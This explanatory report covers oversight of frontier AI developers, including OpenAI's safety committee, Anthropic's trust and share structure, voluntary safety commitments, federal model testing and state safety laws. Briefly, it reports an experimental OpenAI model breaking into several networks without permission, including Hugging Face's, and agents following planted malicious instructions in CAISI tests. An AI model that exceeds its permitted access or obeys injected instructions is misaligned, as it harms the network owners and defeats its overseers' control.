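### OpenAI's safety committee and the two states

OpenAI's new board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said that executives would brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

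By then OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise more money. Because it was a Delaware charity based in California, the attorneys general of both states could object. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes a letter in which the company's lawyers defended the plan, and argues that OpenAI most feared anything that slowed its fundraising.

The two states let the plan go ahead in October 2025 after securing 20 concessions, as counted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Only the Foundation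 can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

Not For Private Gain describes one concession as the most important: when OpenAI's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing required of an ordinary public benefit corporation.

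The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can veto a release. The states also wanted some distance between the Foundation and the company it controls. Within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Gioino reported in June 2026 that nearly every Foundation director was also a director of the company, so largely the same people run OpenAI and supervise it. OpenAI did not answer when CalMatters asked how the Foundation would stay independent.

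Outside enforcement is the most promising part of the arrangement. OpenAI and California signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in its governance. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that the two states would monitor the company every quarter and that she would sue if she had to.

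The public does not know whether the committee has ever delayed a model. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays but would not say whether it had, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI postponed a downloadable model in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests, but Altman announced the decision himself and did not indicate that the committee had required it.

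A power over releases may also come too late. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model got into several computer networks without permission, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, where the breach lasted for days, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The 15 states in the coalition allege that the model ran without adequate safeguards. If the committee mainly reviews models that are about to go on sale, it might not learn of such an experiment until something goes wrong.

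### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and chose a different arrangement. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would gradually gain the right to choose a majority of its directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who drafted the arrangement explained it as an attempt to adjust ordinary corporate governance because Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful.

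The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security.

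The current trustees are an impressive group, but none of them built a career on AI safety. One of the original trustees, Paul Christiano, had done so, but he left in 2024 to join the federal testing body now called CAISI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust was slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. In the first half of 2024 it elected one of Anthropic's five directors and was due to choose a second that July, according to the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It was supposed to have a majority by the end of that year, but did not get one until April 2026, when it added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to a board of seven, according to Anthropic's announcement.

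That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's four directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. By not filling the seat, the trust gave up its majority for more than four months while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

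Trustees cannot stop a release themselves. According to Anthropic's filing for the share sale, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Anthropic must notify the trust before a few major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees who object have to work through the directors they elect. The agreement that governs the trust was still secret in early October, so outsiders could not check what else it allowed.

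### The founders' share

Anthropic went public in November 2026. It expects to net about $117 billion from the sale, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). According to its October filing, *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic created a single "Class F" share for a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters but no right to profits.

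The founders can therefore choose three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four, although one of those four needs additional approval. Investors who bought ordinary shares hold the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the founders. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. If the founders can't reach a majority decision, the votes attached to their share are cast in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. The founders' share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

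If the trust's four directors want to hold back a model that Amodei wants to release, they can outvote the other three directors and dismiss him if he defies them. The founders' 50.1% share doesn't let him remove them, so on this point the trust is stronger than critics of that share tend to assume.

But other people can change the trust's powers. Gioino reported that before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Now the founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust if they act together, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing. Employees receive a separate class of shares with votes on a few matters. Founders and employees acting together also brought Altman back to OpenAI, but at Anthropic they could vote rather than threaten to resign.

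### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The founders of DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, got Google to promise an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014. Google never named the board's members. DeepMind later spent years seeking more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. DeepMind's health business had a panel of outside reviewers who published critical annual reports, but the panel closed after Google absorbed that business in 2018. Since then DeepMind has relied on councils of its own staff to review its models and research.

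Microsoft also uses internal reviewers. It set up an AI ethics committee, Aether, in 2017, and a year later Eric Horvitz, one of the committee's leaders, said the company had given up significant sales on its advice. Few outside boards can claim that much influence. Microsoft also shared a safety board with OpenAI that was supposed to approve major releases. But in late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft at first denied this to The New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it.

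Meta has no outside body that can delay the release of an AI model. Its executives decide on releases under the company's published safety framework, and its directors would find it hard to overrule Mark Zuckerberg because of his voting control. Elon Musk's xAI has no known outside safety board either. It registered as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported, while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

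| Question | Google council, 2019 | Axon ethics board, 2018–2022 | OpenAI safety committee, since 2024 | Anthropic trust, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Google | Axon | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The existing trustees |
| Who pays? | Presumably Google | Presumably Axon | Presumably OpenAI | Presumably Anthropic; trustees hold no stake |
| What can it see? | Whatever Google chose to show it | Products that Axon brought to it | Safety tests of major models | Advance notice of a few major steps |
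| What can it compel? | Nothing | Nothing | A delay to a release | The election or removal of four of seven directors |
| What may it publish? | Google planned a summary of its discussions | Its own reports | Its proceedings are confidential | It need not publish anything |
| What follows if the company ignores it? | Members could resign | Most members did resign | The two states could sue | It could replace its directors |

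### Speed and inside knowledge

Supporters can point out that these bodies do a job no federal agency can. A committee inside the company can see test results as soon as engineers have them and ask for another week of work before anyone outside knows the model exists.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, to around 40 organisations working on cyber defence, Fortune (2026) reported. No regulator had ordered the limit, and the company gave up sales by imposing it. There is no public evidence that the trust influenced the decision. Anthropic had also held back an early version of Claude in 2022, before it had a trust. In 2019, OpenAI's managers temporarily withheld GPT-2, a text generator, because they feared people would use it to produce convincing fake text.

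These decisions support the claim that a company can act faster than a government. They provide little evidence about whether overseers work, because in each case the managers seem to have wanted the delay. A safety board is useful when it stops managers who want to go ahead, and there is no confirmed example of that at OpenAI or Anthropic. The closest example is from another company, Axon, which decided not to put facial recognition on body cameras.

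Overseers may also know less than their position suggests. OpenAI's directors did not hear about ChatGPT from their chief executive, and Microsoft began its test in India without waiting for the shared safety board. Directors can dismiss an executive who lies, but they must first discover the lie, and they lack the FTC's power to demand sworn testimony.

Government can also act quickly, as the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic showed. But an internal committee could probably have chosen a less drastic step than taking whole models off the market, such as removing one dangerous ability.

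### When money or staff loyalty is at stake

Critics argue that safety boards give way as soon as they become expensive. In a paper that Gioino describes, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard doctoral student Idan Reiter go further, arguing that people appointed to guard a company's mission can end up damaging it.

The main precedent for these boards and trusts is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop selling through the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold pension fund investments in Unilever. The next year Unilever overruled the directors by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman is still in charge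 and the directors most concerned about safety have left.

Fried is right about what happened at OpenAI, but WilmerHale's finding makes those events a less clear test of safety oversight than he suggests. The paper also found only three companies that had ever given mission guardians this kind of power over investors, which is too few to establish a rule. The third is Anthropic, whose trust has not yet been in a public dispute.

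The other cases support the critics' argument to varying degrees. Google's council collapsed under pressure from staff, but they thought one of its members was unfit to judge ethical questions, and no product or profit was at stake. Axon's board failed to persuade the company internally but prevailed in public. Its members probably did better than OpenAI's directors because they told the public what they objected to. OpenAI's committee works in confidence and Anthropic's trust doesn't have to publish anything, so neither is well placed to do the same.

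Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because investors could abolish the trust, which he expected would make trustees cautious. "The guardians have some power," he said, "but they can't go too far." This is more reassuring for investors than for people who hope the trust would block a dangerous model worth billions of dollars. Founders and employees now seem to hold the power to abolish the trust. They may care more about safety than outside investors did, but they also own many shares, whose price would fall if Anthropic stopped releasing models.

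In the short term, Anthropic could afford to delay a new model. It has contracts to pay about $70.7 billion in the year from the end of September 2026, mostly for computing, and the share sale alone raised more than that. A delay of a few months would hurt its position more than its ability to pay its bills. But its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, which it can meet only if it keeps growing. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too.

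Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some protection if they put safety first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests against the price. But they may also decide that the public benefits most from a faster release, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for getting the balance wrong, which leaves out people harmed by a model. Sarah Kreps, who runs a technology policy institute at Cornell, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

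OpenAI's promises are easier to enforce because two attorneys general, Jennings and California's Rob Bonta, can go to court over them. If keeping those promises starts to cost OpenAI money, Jennings and Bonta will have to decide how firmly to hold the company to them. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the states to modify the 2025 agreement because the company's structure was making investors reluctant to pay a good price for its shares.

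## Voluntary commitments and government testing of AI models

Delaware and California can sue OpenAI if it breaks the promises it made during its restructuring. No one can enforce most of the other promises that AI developers have made since 2023, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. A few of these promises have since become state law.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

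In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous flaws before release, with outside help, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The other commitments included paying outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated images and sound, and publishing each model's abilities and limits.

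The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The original text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it did not cover GPT-4.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies, including Samsung, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and most of the big American developers, signed them at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks from its models and which risks it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that threshold. But Tech Monitor reported that the signers had no common definition of the thresholds, so each company could choose its own after taking outside advice.

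A framework is essentially a set of if-then rules. For example, a company might commit to strengthening its security once a model can give a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it, the company must have the stronger protections in place before release. The company sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, so this is self-regulation in the strict sense.

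Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such a framework by March 2025, but several companies that had signed the Seoul commitments still had not published one.

### Measuring compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

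The companies scored 53% on average, and the first seven to sign averaged 69%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria, Anthropic 24 and Apple four, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three criteria. Only Anthropic reported a programme to detect insider threats. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right, because with 11 zeros and a top score of two-thirds, the average could be at most 21%.

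A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had not agreed to publish security details, and a very detailed account might help a thief. Some signers, such as Palantir and Salesforce, mostly used or sold other companies' models and had fewer weights to protect. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models.

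Some of the high scores are misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them got most of their marks automatically because they didn't make models that produce either. The other half averaged 84%. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse.

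The study cannot show whether the White House commitments changed what companies did, because nearly every large American AI developer signed them. King and Lenox, by contrast, could compare members of the chemical industry's programme with non-members. Most of the AI developers would probably have tested their models anyway, if only to avoid embarrassment. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after signing, companies report what they have done, which would make later studies easier.

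Two other assessments from December 2025 were no more positive. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so part of the fall may reflect a stricter test. Two of Wang's co-authors also work on the index, so its scores are not fully independent of Wang's.

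### Promises that companies changed

In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very advanced AI. In 2024 it disbanded the research team, which Fortune reported had never received anything close to that share. In 2025 xAI missed its own deadline for a final safety framework by about three months. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing the model's safety report.

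Companies have also rewritten their safety frameworks. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

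The argument is plausible, and it is also a good reason for rules that apply to every developer. A promise that lapses when competitors misbehave gives the public little protection when they need it most. The FTC could do little about such changes, because a company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it has probably not deceived anyone.

### The federal testing center

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department in November 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Late that year, it published its first test results jointly with its British counterpart, covering one model from each company. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its focus to national security and foreign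 competition.

Cooperation has led to security fixes. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of that computer. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. No penalty was needed, because OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to fix them.

In September 2025 CAISI published a much harsher report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on than agents built on leading American models. It did not need DeepSeek's permission for the test, because anyone can download the company's model weights.

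CAISI needs permission to test models whose weights are secret, which include most of the leading American ones. If a developer declines, CAISI can't demand the model, delay its release or impose a fine. Even a developer that agrees may be slow to cooperate. Four companies promised the British institute early access in 2023, but three had not provided it by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

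The center has become weaker in 2026. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Congress told the FTC to spend at least that much on removing intimate images alone. The center hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

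The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could now alter or withhold findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more money and influence. Both could happen, but while the reports stay secret, outsiders will be able to see any increase in funding but not whether findings were altered or withheld.

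Scale AI, a private partner of the center, is still publishing. In October it released a test of the risk that models pose in chemistry, developed through the partnership, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale sells services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. These ties don't make the test biased, and other researchers can examine it because it is published. But if the center had more staff, it would have less need for a supplier close to the companies the center tests.

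Roll Call reported that the House bill to establish the center in law would also authorise its funding. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company that prefers one federal tester to different rules in every state has a business reason to ask for this, but the center needs the help regardless.

### California and New York make some promises compulsory

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 made the main Seoul promise a legal duty for the largest developers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

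| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main targets | Developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million | Largely the same companies |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models |
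| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator |

Neither state tells companies how safe their models must be, so companies still choose their own thresholds. In California, they can lower them if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. But a company that ignores its framework, or lies about following it, now breaks the law in California. That is a big improvement on the Seoul commitments, which had no penalties.

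SB 53 defines a serious incident narrowly. It mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's bogus visa applications and false police tip would probably not have qualified. The penalties are also small for a company that takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so a fine would matter mainly for the bad publicity.

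The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated these terms away before signing.

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but people can sue under other laws. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach under a California computer crime statute, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

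### The attempt to override state laws

Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needs a court or Congress to block these laws.

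In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would replace SB 53, the RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law, SB 315, but leave child safety laws in place.

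Overriding state laws would not necessarily weaken oversight. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, and its daily penalties could be much heavier than either state's fines. Developers would have one set of rules, with stricter duties for larger companies. However, the states would have to give up existing laws and rely on enforcement by a federal government that has recently struggled to keep a director at its testing center.

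### The dispute over private evaluators

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would license private evaluators to examine AI models, because the government has too few experts to examine every model itself. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft also relies on private evaluators but would not require them to have a licence.

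Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal court to block the model, using California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

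Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, predicts that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim also criticises the court test. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but the draft does not mention the harm the model might do if it stayed on the market. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

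Anthropic has a reasonable case for involving a court. In June the Commerce Department forced the company's best models off the market with an unpublished letter, and a judge would have made the department explain the decision. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on AI that escapes its developer's control. But judges can restrain an arbitrary official and still consider the danger from AI models.

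Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this misses the point, because lawmakers learn from a company's opening proposal what it would settle for.

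Licensing would help keep out incompetent evaluators, but it wouldn't remove the incentive Bullock describes. The auditors in Gujarat also had to be certified, and many still filed false reports for the plants that paid them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators, which is closer to what worked in Gujarat.

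Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord that Trump announced in September. They promised to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor to assess those controls, and have a committee of directors review the findings. In early December they agreed to some dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company will form a safety monitoring team and hire its auditor by December 31. By January 31, each will adopt minimum internal standards and aim to hold the committee's first review.

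The auditors have no set deadline. Each company will write the standards its auditor applies, much as Facebook designed the privacy programme that PwC assessed.

Even some auditors want stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN warns in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Desai's and Sullivan's firms could profit from rules that favour established auditors, but cut-price audits were a real problem in Gujarat.

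### A first step toward law, or a way to delay it?

Online advertisers tried self-regulation in 2000, when a group of them, the Network Advertising Initiative, agreed on a privacy code that let people opt out of targeted advertising. The FTC praised the code but asked Congress for a law as well, because the code could not bind companies that stayed out. In 2001 a new FTC chairman dropped the request. According to the World Privacy Forum, a research group, the initiative shrank from about a dozen members to two within a few years.

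The initiative later recovered, but its opt-out worked badly. The opt-out was stored in a cookie, so people who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted their opt-out. In 2011 Jonathan Mayer, the Stanford student who later caught Google evading Safari's settings, found that at least eight members left tracking cookies in place after promising to stop tracking. In 2012 the industry promised at a White House event to respect browsers' "Do Not Track" setting, but its main trade group walked out of talks on the details the next year.

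California passed a privacy law that took effect in 2020. Two years later the cosmetics chain Sephora paid the state $1.2 million, partly for ignoring an opt-out signal from customers' browsers. Californians had waited about 20 years for an opt-out backed by penalties, and Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. The advertisers' code contributed to the delay by giving opponents of a law a voluntary alternative to cite, but members of Congress also disagreed about what a law should say.

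AI developers' promises have a better record so far. California turned the Seoul commitment into law after 16 months. By then several companies had written safety frameworks, so it was hard for them to argue that the task was impossible, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Voluntary commitments can also cover foreign companies, and governments can revise them faster than a statute, which helps while nobody is sure which tests work. Mark Zuckerberg described the 2026 accord as "a start".

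The accord says that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But it sets no date, and companies had already taken or promised some of those steps. Trump said the same day that the government would not limit AI's development. House Speaker Mike Johnson, defending the voluntary agreement, told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas of a House task force on AI, Duball reported. However, if those ideas are obsolete, that is a reason to write new ones.

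Voluntary commitments therefore seem to have sped up legislation in California, where lawmakers already wanted it, and given federal leaders a reason to wait. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the accord, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If Congress overrides the state laws before a federal regulator is ready to enforce new ones, developers' safety frameworks will in practice be voluntary again.
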